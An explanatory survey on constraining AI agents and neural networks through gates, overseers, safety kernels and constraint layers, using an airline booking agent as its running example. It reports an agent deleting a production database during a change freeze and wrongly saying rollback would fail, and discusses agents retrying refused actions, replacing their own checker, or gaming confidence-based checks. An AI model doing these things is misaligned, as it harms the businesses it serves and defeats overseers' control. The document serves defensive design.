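# Constraining neural networks by system design: symbolic rules, overseers and component boundaries

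## What does it mean to constrain a neural network by design?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, scoring the results and adjusting each weight slightly to improve the score. Constraining a network by design means adding something to the system that can override the network's output, so that certain outputs cannot take effect whatever the weights are. The addition may be a mathematical operation, a filter, a rule-checking program, a second network or a person.

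A neural network's raw output is always numbers, and the surrounding software gives them meaning. A network that forecasts demand for a flight outputs a single number. One that sorts photographs of luggage outputs a score for each class of bag. A language model outputs a score for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next; software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In an agent, the model (the trained network at the centre) chooses actions as well as words, usually by writing a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a function for other software to run, such as issuing a refund.

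Training makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out. In language models, this is partly because the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Software can always take the top-scoring token instead of sampling, but ruling out bad outputs then requires knowing which inputs give a bad token the top score, and nobody can try every input. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that testing covers a finite set of samples, while a proof would cover every input. Engineers have applied tools that find such proofs to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The effort grows exponentially with a network's depth and width, though, so these tools can't handle large language models unless they work on a much simplified version.

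Instructions have a similar weakness. A rule in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, is just another input. It changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, often by a lot, but not the mechanism that produces them.

### An airline agent and its policy

One example is an airline's service agent that can look up, change and refund bookings. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates such an agent to test how well language models follow company rules. Its database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's 13 tools write to the database. They book reservations, cancel them, change their flights, passengers or bags, and send compensation certificates. The other seven look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

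A written policy sets out what the agent may do. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may not move a basic economy ticket to another flight. It may cancel a trip only if the customer has flown no part of it and at least one of these conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer bought travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling (health or weather). According to the policy, the booking software does not check these rules, so the agent must check them before it calls the function.

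In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested several commercial models on 50 airline tasks from a later version of the benchmark, running each task four times with the policy only in the prompt. GPT 5.4 got 46 percent of the tasks right in all four runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 72 percent. In 24 of the tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids. GPT 5.4 handled 18 of those correctly in every run, and Sonnet handled 23. On Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public leaderboard, eleven agents have compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99. Better models score closer to 1, but even a high score only measures how often an agent complied in a set of test conversations.

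### Where a constraint can sit

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket, bought last week, because of a change of plan. The policy forbids it, but the model computes its scores and software uses them to pick tokens, one at a time, that spell out a cancellation call with a booking number. Other software reads the call and runs the function, which changes the database, and a refund goes out five to seven business days later. A designer can intervene at four points in this process.

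The earliest place to apply a constraint is inside the network, where a final layer can reshape the output so that it never contains forbidden values. For example, if a network outputs the size of a compensation certificate, the layer could cap it at the policy's $100 per passenger. This method works better for numbers than for prose.

Software can next constrain the choice of each token. It can set the probability of some tokens to zero before one is picked, so that the booking number in the call can only be one of this customer's own. However, the filter works on unfinished text and contains no information about insurance unless someone adds it.

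The third place to apply a constraint is after the network chooses an action and before the system executes it. The tool call is complete at that point but has not run, so a program can look up the cabin class and the booking date and block the call. Much of the recent work on checking agents focuses on this point.

Last, a constraint can sit above the whole system, where a program or person watches the agent's conduct over time and can stop it, reverse its actions or give control to something else. A supervisor who sees refunds triple overnight has time to freeze them, because the money doesn't move for five to seven days. The Simplex architecture, a control-engineering design that switches from a complex controller to a simple trusted backup, also belongs at this level.

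### The parts of a constraint, and its two kinds of error

A working constraint needs four parts, wherever it sits. The specification is the full statement of what the system must and must not do. The check compares an output with the specification. Override authority is the power to block, change or replace the model's output; without it, the check can only record violations. The fallback is what the system does once it has overridden the model.

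Conventional computer security has long kept the first three apart. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey by an IBM security researcher, describes the standard arrangement, in which one component stores the policies, a second decides whether a request violates them, and a third intercepts the request and enforces the decision. An airline using this arrangement could extend its 24-hour cancellation window to 48 hours by editing the stored policy, without changing the agent.

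The fallback gets less attention than it deserves. When an agent's action is blocked in mid-conversation, the agent still has to respond to the customer. The guard that Kang and colleagues designed sends the agent a message of one to three sentences naming the missing step, such as the customer's confirmation. Another option is to hand the customer to a human. Blocking is also limited because a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot force one, as Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) note in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* If the agent ignores a customer who is entitled to a refund, a gate on refunds does not help.

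Any check that judges uncertain cases will make two kinds of mistake. A miss lets an unacceptable output through, and a false block stops an acceptable one. Suppose the check estimates, for each refund, the probability p that it breaks the policy, and blocks the refund when p exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more bad refunds but also more good ones, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of mistake, because the estimates stay the same.

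When a system should block an action depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose an action has probability p of being wrong, letting a wrong action through costs m, and blocking a correct one costs f. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p × m > (1 − p) × f, which simplifies to p > f / (f + m). If a wrongful refund costs an airline $500 and stopping a legitimate one costs $25 of a clerk's time, the threshold is 25/525, or just under 5 percent. The airline should therefore stop even a refund that is 95 percent likely to be legitimate. If a clerk's time costs more or the refunds are smaller, the threshold rises and the airline should let more refunds through.

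False blocks are easy to overlook if one counts only the violations caught. Kang and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.6 behind ToolGuard, an existing code-based guard that inspects the contents of each tool call. With the guard, the agent handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly in every run, up from 23 without it. But of the 26 tasks that required changing an airline booking, it completed only 5 in every run, down from 13.

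Giving a check more information can improve both figures at once, unlike changing its threshold. PolicyGuard, the researchers' own check, is a language model that reads the policy and the whole conversation. With it, Sonnet reached 24 and 15. In a separate test with GPT 5.4, the researchers hid what the customer and the agent said from a version of the guard, and no legitimate task succeeded in 104 runs. This happened because a booking call made after the customer has said yes can be identical to one made without asking, so a check that sees only the call must give both the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

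### Strict or fuzzy rules, hard or soft enforcement

Baracaldo sorts constraints on two scales. The first describes the policy, which ranges from strict ("remove social security numbers") to fuzzy ("avoid flattery"). The second describes the enforcement, which ranges from soft to hard. Hard enforcement uses a deterministic mechanism whose result does not depend on whether the model follows the policy. Soft enforcement relies on a learned model's output, so it succeeds only with some probability. Baracaldo advises using hard enforcement wherever the policy is strict enough to allow it, and accepting soft enforcement for fuzzy policies because nothing better exists for them.

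The airline simulation contains both kinds of enforcement. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the booking function returns an error, whatever else the model writes. The free-baggage allowance is just as strict a rule, with a number for every cabin and membership tier, but the function accepts any count of paid bags the agent enters. Baracaldo calls this second arrangement, a strict rule backed only by a prompt, "Pretty Please" enforcement, and τ-bench is one example.

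The two scales are not fully independent. Even a rule that sounds as strict as "The customer must say yes first" can only be checked by interpreting what somebody wrote. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements they drew from the airline policy depend on the dialogue or on earlier lookups. Sometimes a designer can change the interface so that the customer presses a confirmation button, which gives the program a yes-or-no value to test instead of text to interpret.

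Baracaldo's main example of misplaced trust in a prompt is the deletion of a production database, the live database a business runs on. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on all changes. When asked about recovery, the agent at first replied that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

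Under the freeze, the model was instructed to leave the database alone but could still delete it. In a post carried by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". "Categorically" is fair for an agent that works on the development side, provided the separation holds, because without a connection to the live data the agent cannot delete it, however it interprets its instructions. An agent whose job requires access to live data needs some other protection.

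Zhang and colleagues measured how much hard enforcement helps by keeping the rules the same and varying only how they were communicated or enforced. Their agent ran a purchasing project in which steps depended on one another and no step was to be repeated without a new order. With only the conversation as a guide, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model running without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38 percent of the projects without an error. An accurate checklist on every turn raised that to 55 percent, a direct instruction on every turn raised it to 84 percent, and a gate that refused forbidden steps raised it to 98 percent. In one episode the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but carried it out again. With the gate in place, even a trivial program that attempted every requested step scored 99 percent.

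The advantage shrinks in other settings. With reasoning switched on, the gate and the direct instructions no longer differed significantly. On the airline benchmark, the gate lifted the large model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On a test where the agent had to recognise a cue in free text to act at the right moment, the gate enforced a model's reading of that text even when it was wrong, and the smaller agent did worse than with no help.

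### Leaving no way round the check

A hard check is of little use if the agent can reach the same result by another path. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) addresses this with the design principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The related idea of a reference monitor, a single tamper-proof component through which all access must pass, goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972).

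If the airline put a gate only on cancellations, the agent could still send a $100 certificate to a customer who isn't entitled to one. PolicyGuard prevents this by covering all six tools that write to the database. It does not cover what the agent says, so the agent can still promise a refund without calling any tool, and a customer may well hold the airline to it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also asked designers to keep the protection mechanism as simple and small as possible. This matters for the checker because people must be able to trust it where they cannot trust the network. The airline's cancellation rule depends on six yes-or-no facts: whether the customer has flown any part of the trip, booked within 24 hours, holds a business ticket, or bought insurance, whether the airline cancelled the flight, and whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. These facts give 64 combinations,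 and an auditor can compare the program's answer with the policy for every one in an afternoon, which nobody can do for a language model. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so if a lookup fails, the cancellation does not go through.

Five of the six facts come from the airline's own records. The sixth, the reason for cancelling, comes from the conversation. If the checker accepts the model's output for that fact without verifying it, it will approve a refund even when the reported illness doesn't exist.

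## How does deciding what may overrule a model differ from deciding how components connect?

Deciding what may overrule a model is a separate design decision from deciding how components connect. The program that checks cancellations for the airline involves both decisions. Its designers let it block what the model has chosen, and they placed it between the model and a booking database.

Deciding what may overrule a model means deciding whose decision stands when parts of a system disagree. If an airline's model writes a cancellation call and a checker finds that the policy forbids it, the design has to determine whether the refund goes out. How the components connect is a separate decision about what passes between them and which ones the airline can replace without changing the rest. It is recorded in a description of the component boundaries, or interfaces: the format of a tool call, the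 booking fields the checker can read, and the messages that go back to the model.

An airline can decide what may overrule its agent without deciding how the agent's components connect, or the other way around. Suppose it buys the agent as a sealed product, with the model, prompt, tools and policy in one package that only the vendor can open. The contract gives the duty manager a switch that cuts the product off from the booking system, and nothing the agent writes can restore the connection. The manager clearly has the authority to overrule the agent, but can do so only by stopping everything it does. The airline can't replace individual parts, so when a better model comes out, it has to wait for the vendor or discard the whole product.

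Now suppose the airline builds the agent itself, with a standard format for tool calls and a choice of four models from different companies. Staff can switch models in minutes without changing the tools or the database. The software runs every call as written, whichever model is in use. Switching models may make forbidden refunds rarer, but no part of the system can stop one.

The two questions are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. The central rule in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, is that a model should produce "verifiable intent" for other software to examine and should not hold "direct execution authority". This rule is about authority, but its name, the Decoupling Principle, sounds like advice about structure.

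### An upgrade method that needed an override

Engineers now know the Simplex architecture, with its trusted backup controller, as a safety design, and *GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to a whole hierarchy of learned agents. But Simplex began as an answer to a structural problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) sought to make it safe to upgrade a system while it was running. It was aimed at factories and defence systems whose owners kept outdated computers because changing anything was too risky.

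Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi describe a research department that improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant with fairly simple changes to the control logic. The line manager persuaded the company not to install them, because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. A year later, in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (1996), they added that off-the-shelf components make upgrades harder to avoid, because the vendor drives them. An airline that rents its model from an AI company has much the same difficulty avoiding upgrades.

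The usual way to make such systems reliable was to run the same program on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. This protects against a broken computer, but not against a design error, since every copy contains it. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If an engineer upgrades one of three computers, the two old ones outvote it whenever its output differs, so the upgrade has no effect, however good it is. If the engineer upgrades two, the new version has the majority, and a bug in it brings down the system.

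Sha and colleagues' solution was analytic redundancy. Two components are analytically redundant if both meet a given set of requirements, even when their outputs differ. Their example is an aeroplane's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but deliver enough oxygen to keep the passengers alive. In a control system, the requirements are constraints on the input and output data and on the state of the plant (the machinery under control). They don't restrict a controller's internal workings, so a new controller can work quite differently from the old one.

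With such constraints, the computers no longer need to compare outputs. One leads, and the others check whether it keeps the plant within the constraints. If a majority find a violation, they remove the leader and choose another. The removal happens within twice the longest sampling period (the interval at which a computer reads the sensors) after the violation becomes detectable, which is 40 milliseconds if the slowest computer takes a reading every 20 milliseconds. A single upgraded computer can therefore take control and keep it as long as it keeps the plant within the constraints.

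The upgrades themselves rely on a standard building block, the replacement unit, which consists of one or more running processes with a common template for communication. A replacement has four stages:

1. The system creates the new unit.
2. It feeds the new unit live input and any state information it needs, and monitors the output without using it.
3. An upgrade manager waits for that output to converge to a stable point.
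4. The system turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's on, after which it can delete the old unit.

An airline could test a new model in a similar way by letting it read real conversations and write tool calls that the system doesn't execute. The parallel is imperfect because the customer is replying to the old model, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a language model's output to converge.

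A unit that passes all four stages can still fail later, so Sha and colleagues added an optional safety unit for machinery that does not fail safely by itself. The safety unit contains a trusted controller. The application units in its module can communicate only with one another and with the safety unit, so everything that leaves the module goes through the safety unit, perhaps including signals to physical devices. They call this "a necessary condition" for the safety unit to hold the others in a safe state. They also considered a unit that sends nothing improper but uses up the processor's time, which would leave the safety unit unable to act. One remedy is to give safety units higher priority than application units.

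Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller keeps upright by moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers say these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, reduces the decision to an if-then rule: if the pendulum is well within the region where the trusted controller can keep it balanced, the system uses the new controller's command, and otherwise it uses the trusted one's. A second prototype with three computers withstood even malicious changes by someone with full administrator privileges on one of them. Sha and colleagues give no counts of trials or failures. Letting an audience insert bugs is still a harder test than most software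 gets, but a pendulum is a simple machine, and engineers can calculate when it is about to fall.

### What the override may assume

The upgrade scheme saves work only if engineers do not have to repeat the safety argument for every new unit. The guarantee must therefore hold whatever the new unit does. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, takes a precise version of this requirement from the computer scientist John Rushby. A kernel is a small trusted part of a program that enforces a safety rule P. To do so, it must control all the variables that P mentions, and P must hold after any sequence of operations inside or outside the kernel:

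∀α ∈ op\*: P(α)

Here op\* is the set of all such sequences. The formula does not refer to the quality of the other software, so replacing that software cannot make the formula false. At the airline, P might be "no refund goes out for a cancellation that the policy forbids". A checker on the agent's tool calls does not control that variable if a program in the finance department can also issue refunds.

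This kind of guarantee rules out wrong actions, which Rushby (1989) calls faults of commission in *Kernels for Safety?*. The Simplex safety unit can also supply a missing action, such as the push that keeps a pendulum upright, because it has its own controller.

Agents make the requirement harder to meet, because a model can try again after a refusal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that tests each proposed action separately and lets a bad one through 5 percent of the time. If every proposal is bad and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gets through within k tries is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40 percent for ten tries and 92 percent for fifty. The model doesn't have to be adversarial for this to happen, as long as it keeps retrying. The overall risk is therefore 5 percent only if the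 model stops after one refusal, and an airline that switches to a model that retries more often weakens its guarantee even if the gate stays the same.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to work out the whole set of permissible actions without relying on the model's proposal, and to bound the chance that the set contains any bad action. They prove that a limit on the risk of executing a bad proposal holds for every model exactly when the gate meets this condition. If a deterministic program selects the set, the probability of a safety violation over the whole run is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is wrong at some point, and η is the risk left over in the design-time safety argument, which covers the fallback. Neither term depends on the model, so a worse model triggers the fallback more often but does not raise the limit on violations.

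The airline's program for checking cancellations comes close to this standard, because repeating a refused request doesn't change the result. But if the program accepts the model's reason for cancelling without verifying it, the model could give a different reason on each try. Wan and colleagues describe an even more obvious mistake, a rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence. A model that always reports full confidence is then never checked.

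Some overseers inherently depend on a particular model. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers for signs of, say, deceptive intent. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that further training of the model often degrades a monitor built for the earlier version. The pendulum's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the new controller, but it does depend on working sensors, and Crenshaw notes that a faulty one could have let the pendulum fall. A part of a system can be replaced freely only if the override's guarantee assumes nothing about it; otherwise, changing that part requires a new safety argument.

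An override that relies on few assumptions about the system it checks may also lack the information to catch some errors. The traffic signals that Ammann studied already had a hardware unit outside the controller, which monitored the lights and forced them into a flashing mode if it detected danger. It worked with any control software and caught even short circuits. But it applied the same minimum delay at every junction, 2.6 seconds before conflicting traffic got a green light. If a traffic engineer had specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red for a fast road, the unit would still accept a delay of 5 seconds, one second too short. Ammann's kernel sits inside the controller's software, where it can read the local settings and catch this error. However, a city that replaces the whole controller also replaces the kernel. Ammann recommends having both the hardware unit and the kernel.

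### Boundaries that leave one route

An override also depends on how components are connected, because it can only stop what reaches it. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explains this with a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" part handles the computer's unencrypted data, a "black" part handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red and black must also exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a second channel bypasses the encryption unit. Rushby puts a program called a censor on that channel to check whether the traffic looks like legitimate headers.

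The software in the red part is too large to verify, but Rushby argues that nobody has to verify it, provided that these two channels are the only ones between red and black. If each part sits in its own box, with only the listed wires between them, the wiring prevents any other communication, and the censor is the only software whose correctness matters for security. The censor reduces leakage through the bypass to an acceptable level but does not eliminate it.

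A boundary can also restrict the form of what passes through it. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe a sorting program with an unreliable component backed by a reliable one. A simple bubble sort can repair a list that the unreliable component leaves in the wrong order, but not one whose items it has corrupted. The slides therefore propose an interface that lets the unreliable component rearrange a protected list but not write to it.

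*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a similar interface for AI agents. The model selects an action from a finite list of types and fills in the parameters. A deterministic program, the gate, allows or denies the action, and a trusted adapter then writes the real call, so the model never issues a raw command to a privileged tool. As long as every action goes through the gate, no model output can cause an action that the gate denies. The guarantee covers only permission, so an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful one. Wan and colleagues' proof also assumes a single gate on a single path, whereas the airline's agent can affect a customer through its words as well as its tool calls.

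An override can also disrupt how components work together, because it puts a different component in charge. Feiler and Li's *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes a Simplex prototype in which two inverted pendulums carry a rod on their tips while a coordinator sends each one target positions. The trusted controller keeps its pendulum upright but ignores the targets. When one pendulum switches to the trusted controller, only the other still follows the coordinator's instructions, so the two drift out of line even though each part is working as designed. Feiler and Li solve this by identifying such mismatched combinations in advance, so that when one pendulum is recovering, the coordinator makes the other follow it.

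### Is an override just another component?

A sceptic could argue that deciding what may overrule a model is just part of deciding how components connect. Every override is a program, a device or a person connected to other parts, so a full account of the components and their connections already includes it. Simplex gives this argument some support. Its safety unit is a replacement unit like the rest, and Sha and colleagues describe it as "just a trusted and privileged application unit".

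A wiring diagram does not show which component can overrule another. Two airline systems could have the same model, checker and database, connected in the same order. In one, a "deny" verdict from the checker stops the call. In the other, the system logs the verdict and the call goes ahead. Both use the same message formats and let staff replace the same parts, but the checker can overrule the model only in the first. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes both arrangements in a single design, with a gate that must approve an action before a separate program performs it and an auditor that reviews the records on a schedule. Authority can also stay the same when the structure changes. Rushby's red and black parts could share one processor, with a small kernel keeping them apart, and the censor would have the same power over the bypass.

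The sceptic can fairly reply that the two checkers behave differently, and that behaviour belongs in any proper description of a component. Crenshaw met a version of this objection when looking for a language to describe Simplex. Interfaces, connections and behaviour were "not enough", and the description also needed the safety requirements that determine when to switch controllers. A sufficiently complete description does settle which component prevails. The distinction remains only in that a designer has to specify both how the components connect and which may overrule another, and can specify either in full while forgetting the other.

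The two questions overlap when someone wants to replace the component that can overrule the model. In Simplex, the safety unit and the application units can both run under a management unit that supports upgrades, and engineers can upgrade even the architecture's own building blocks while the system runs. If an application unit could order an upgrade, it could replace the safety unit with one that approves everything, and it would never be overruled again, even though it had broken no rule. A coding agent that can edit the repository where its own gate is stored could do the same. Permission to replace a component is a form of authority over it, so the airline has to decide who may change the checker and make sure the agent cannot.

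## Can a rule be built into a network so that its output cannot break it?

Engineers can build a rule into a network so that no output breaks it, as long as they can write the rule as a condition on the numbers or labels the network produces. A limit of 100 seats sold across two fares can be written this way, unlike "be polite to the customer". They do this by adding a final layer that turns any raw output into one that satisfies the rule. This is called hard enforcement, and it still holds if engineers retrain or replace the rest of the network.

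### From a penalty to a layer

An older approach leaves the output alone and penalises rule-breaking during training. One well-known version is semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose an airline's network looks at a photograph of a bag and gives a probability of 0.6 that it is a surfboard and 0.5 that it is oversized. Every surfboard is oversized, so a surfboard of normal size is an impossible combination. If the two probabilities are independent, the network gives that combination 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the three possible ones. The penalty is

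semantic loss = −log(total probability of the outputs that satisfy the rule)

which comes to −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. It falls to zero only when the impossible combination has no probability left. The training algorithm multiplies the penalty by a factor that the engineer chooses and adds it to the ordinary score for wrong labels, so the network can still trade some rule-breaking for accuracy.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the network does not use the rule after training. This keeps the network fast, but its output is not guaranteed to follow the rule. Even a network with zero semantic loss on every training example could call a new bag a surfboard of normal size.

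### Moving the output to the nearest permitted point

For numerical outputs, a common final layer is a projection, which replaces the raw output with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If y_raw is the raw output for an input x, and C(x) is the set of outputs that the constraints permit for that input, the layer returns

y = argmin ‖z − y_raw‖², over all z in C(x)

The output y is the permitted point z with the smallest squared distance from y_raw. A raw output that is already permitted passes through unchanged.

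Suppose a network sets how many seats on a 100-seat aircraft to sell at a low fare and how many at a high fare, and its raw output is (60, 70), which is 30 seats too many. The layer returns the closest pair that adds up to 100. Subtracting 15 from each number gives that pair, (45, 55), which is about 21 units from the raw output. Taking all 30 seats off the high fare would give (60, 40), which also fits the aircraft but is 30 units away.

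The nearest permitted plan may not be the most profitable one. Engineers therefore often include the layer during training, so that the training algorithm scores the corrected output and the network learns raw outputs that lead to good corrected ones. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared including the layer during training with adding it afterwards, using a network that steered a simulated wheeled robot past three obstacles. The robot got close to its goal without a collision when the layer was present during training, but got stuck near an obstacle along the way when the layer was added only afterwards.

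To train through the layer, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the raw output changes the corrected one. If the first raw number rises from 60 to 61, the excess is 31 seats, the layer takes 15.5 off each number, and the result is (45.5, 54.5). The extra seat in the raw output adds half a seat at the low fare and removes half a seat at the high fare. The algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to combine these rates of change with those of the score and the network, and so works out how to adjust each weight.

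The layer cancels some changes to the raw numbers completely. If both rise by one, to (61, 71), the layer takes 16 off each and returns (45, 55) again. Suppose few people want to fly that day, so the best plan is (30, 40). The corrected output is 15 too high on both numbers, and training should lower them equally. But lowering both raw numbers by the same small amount doesn't change the corrected output, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this example. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this problem gradient saturation.

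Their alternative draws a line from a fixed point inside the permitted region to the raw output, finds where the line crosses the boundary, and outputs a point just short of that crossing. From (20, 20), the line to (60, 70) crosses the 100-seat limit at about (46.7, 53.3), and stopping 90 percent of the way there gives (44, 50). The percentage rises towards 100 as the raw output moves further out, so different raw outputs always give different results and the gradient no longer vanishes in this way. However, the layer never quite reaches the boundary, so if the most profitable plan is to fill the aircraft, the network can only come close to it.

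### What recent layers can enforce

A simple formula can enforce a single limit on a sum, but real problems usually have many constraints at once. Three recent designs differ in which constraints they accept, how closely their outputs satisfy those constraints, and how much computation they need.

| Design | Constraints | Guarantee | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities exact; inequalities approached by iteration | Repeated rounds of simple projections |
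| CAffNet | Linear, in any number | Exact | Up to 2^m − 1 combinations of m constraints |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | Within a chosen tolerance, under certain conditions | Repeated linear approximations |

In all three, the constraints can change with the input. A set of permitted outputs is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Seat limits and budgets produce convex sets, but a rule that two vehicles must not collide does not, because one vehicle can safely pass the other on the left or on the right, while the average of those two paths leads to a collision.

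Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, split convex constraints into two groups that are each easy to project onto. The layer alternates between the groups, with a correction after each round, until the result settles. Training could trace the effect of a small change back through every round, but that takes a lot of memory and computing. The researchers instead use the fact that another round, Φ, leaves a settled result s unchanged:

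s = Φ(s, y_raw)

If y_raw changes slightly, s must change by just enough to keep the equation true. The implicit function theorem turns this condition into a system of linear equations, whose solution gives the rate of change of s without working back through the rounds. The layer has to stop after a finite number of rounds. Its output then satisfies the equalities exactly but may violate an inequality by a small amount, which shrinks with more rounds.

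Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on generated optimisation problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They counted a solution as optimal if it broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5 percent of a conventional solver's. After 50 passes through the training data, Πnet solved the vast majority of the 1,024 test problems of each size. DC3, an earlier method that corrects violations step by step, trained for 1,000 passes by default, but its errors on the large problems were still too big for what the researchers call "any meaningful application". A general-purpose projection layer did better than DC3 but needed about 14 hours of training on those problems.

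CAffNet finds a permitted output without iteration. When the raw output is not permitted, the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary, where at least one constraint holds with equality. For each combination of constraints, the layer therefore finds the nearest point where they all hold with equality. It discards any point that breaks another constraint and keeps the closest of the rest. Suppose the airline may sell at most 50 high-fare seats and 100 seats in total. For a raw output of (60, 70), applying only the total limit gives (45, 55), which has too many high-fare seats. Applying only the high-fare limit gives (60, 50), which is 110 seats. Applying both gives (50, 50), the only candidate that satisfies both limits. The network can also learn to choose a different point along a boundary when the nearest one is not the best.

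In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the network had to choose five numbers to minimise a function, subject to five inequalities and three equalities. On 1,000 test problems, CAffNet broke no constraint and reached an average value of −0.343, against −0.349 for the conventional solver IPOPT. A network constrained only by a penalty during training broke every equality and averaged −0.176. A version of CAffNet built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also broke no constraint but averaged −0.158, so an output can satisfy every constraint and still be a poor solution.

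Exactness made CAffNet slower than the penalised network. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for the 1,000 problems, while the penalised network took about a thousandth of a second and IPOPT took 26 seconds. If each equality counts as two inequalities, the test has 11 constraints and the layer tries 1,023 combinations. Thirty constraints on thirty outputs would give more than a billion combinations. A lighter version that tries fewer combinations got the same results in this test and took about 45 percent less time.

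Nonlinear constraints, such as staying outside an oval obstacle, often have no formula for the nearest permitted point. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates each curved constraint with a straight one at the current point, takes a damped step towards satisfying it, and repeats. Damping shortens the step because the approximation is reliable only near the current point. With the researchers' damping value of 0.3, the excess over the 100-seat limit, which is already a straight constraint, would fall from 30 seats to 3.9, then 0.5, then 0.07, without ever reaching zero. The researchers prove that violations shrink exponentially if the constraints are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough and the process cannot stall at a forbidden point.

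Goertzen and colleagues trained a network to plan ten steps for a wheeled robot driving round an oval obstacle. Each plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer ran for 500 iterations. From 100 random starting points, the objective being minimized was on average 1.4 percent higher than with a conventional solver, compared with 14 percent higher for DC3 and 25 percent higher for a network with only a penalty. The plans still breached the obstacle constraint by up to about 0.006 against a limit of 1, so a careful designer would make the obstacle slightly larger in the constraints than it really is. They also departed from the equations of the robot's motion by up to 0.058, whereas DC3's plans followed them exactly.

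All of these layers work only if at least one permitted output exists. If the airline also had to offer at least 60 seats at each fare, no plan would fit the aircraft and the layer would have nothing valid to return. The system would then need a fallback outside the network.

### Rules about labels

Labels are discrete, so they need a different kind of layer. For any input, this layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In the surfboard example, the network gave 0.3 to an oversized surfboard, 0.2 to an oversized bag of another kind, 0.2 to a normal-sized bag of another kind, and 0.3 to the forbidden combination, a normal-sized surfboard. The layer removes the last of these and divides the others by 0.7, which leaves 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

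Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, work in this way. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, applies the same principle to facts behind the final answer. A network estimates the probability of each fact, and a logical program calculates the probability of each answer:

p(y | x) = (1/Z) × Σ p(c | x), over all sets of facts c that are consistent with the answer y

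Here Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the probability that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability of "go" is therefore 0.08, and the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

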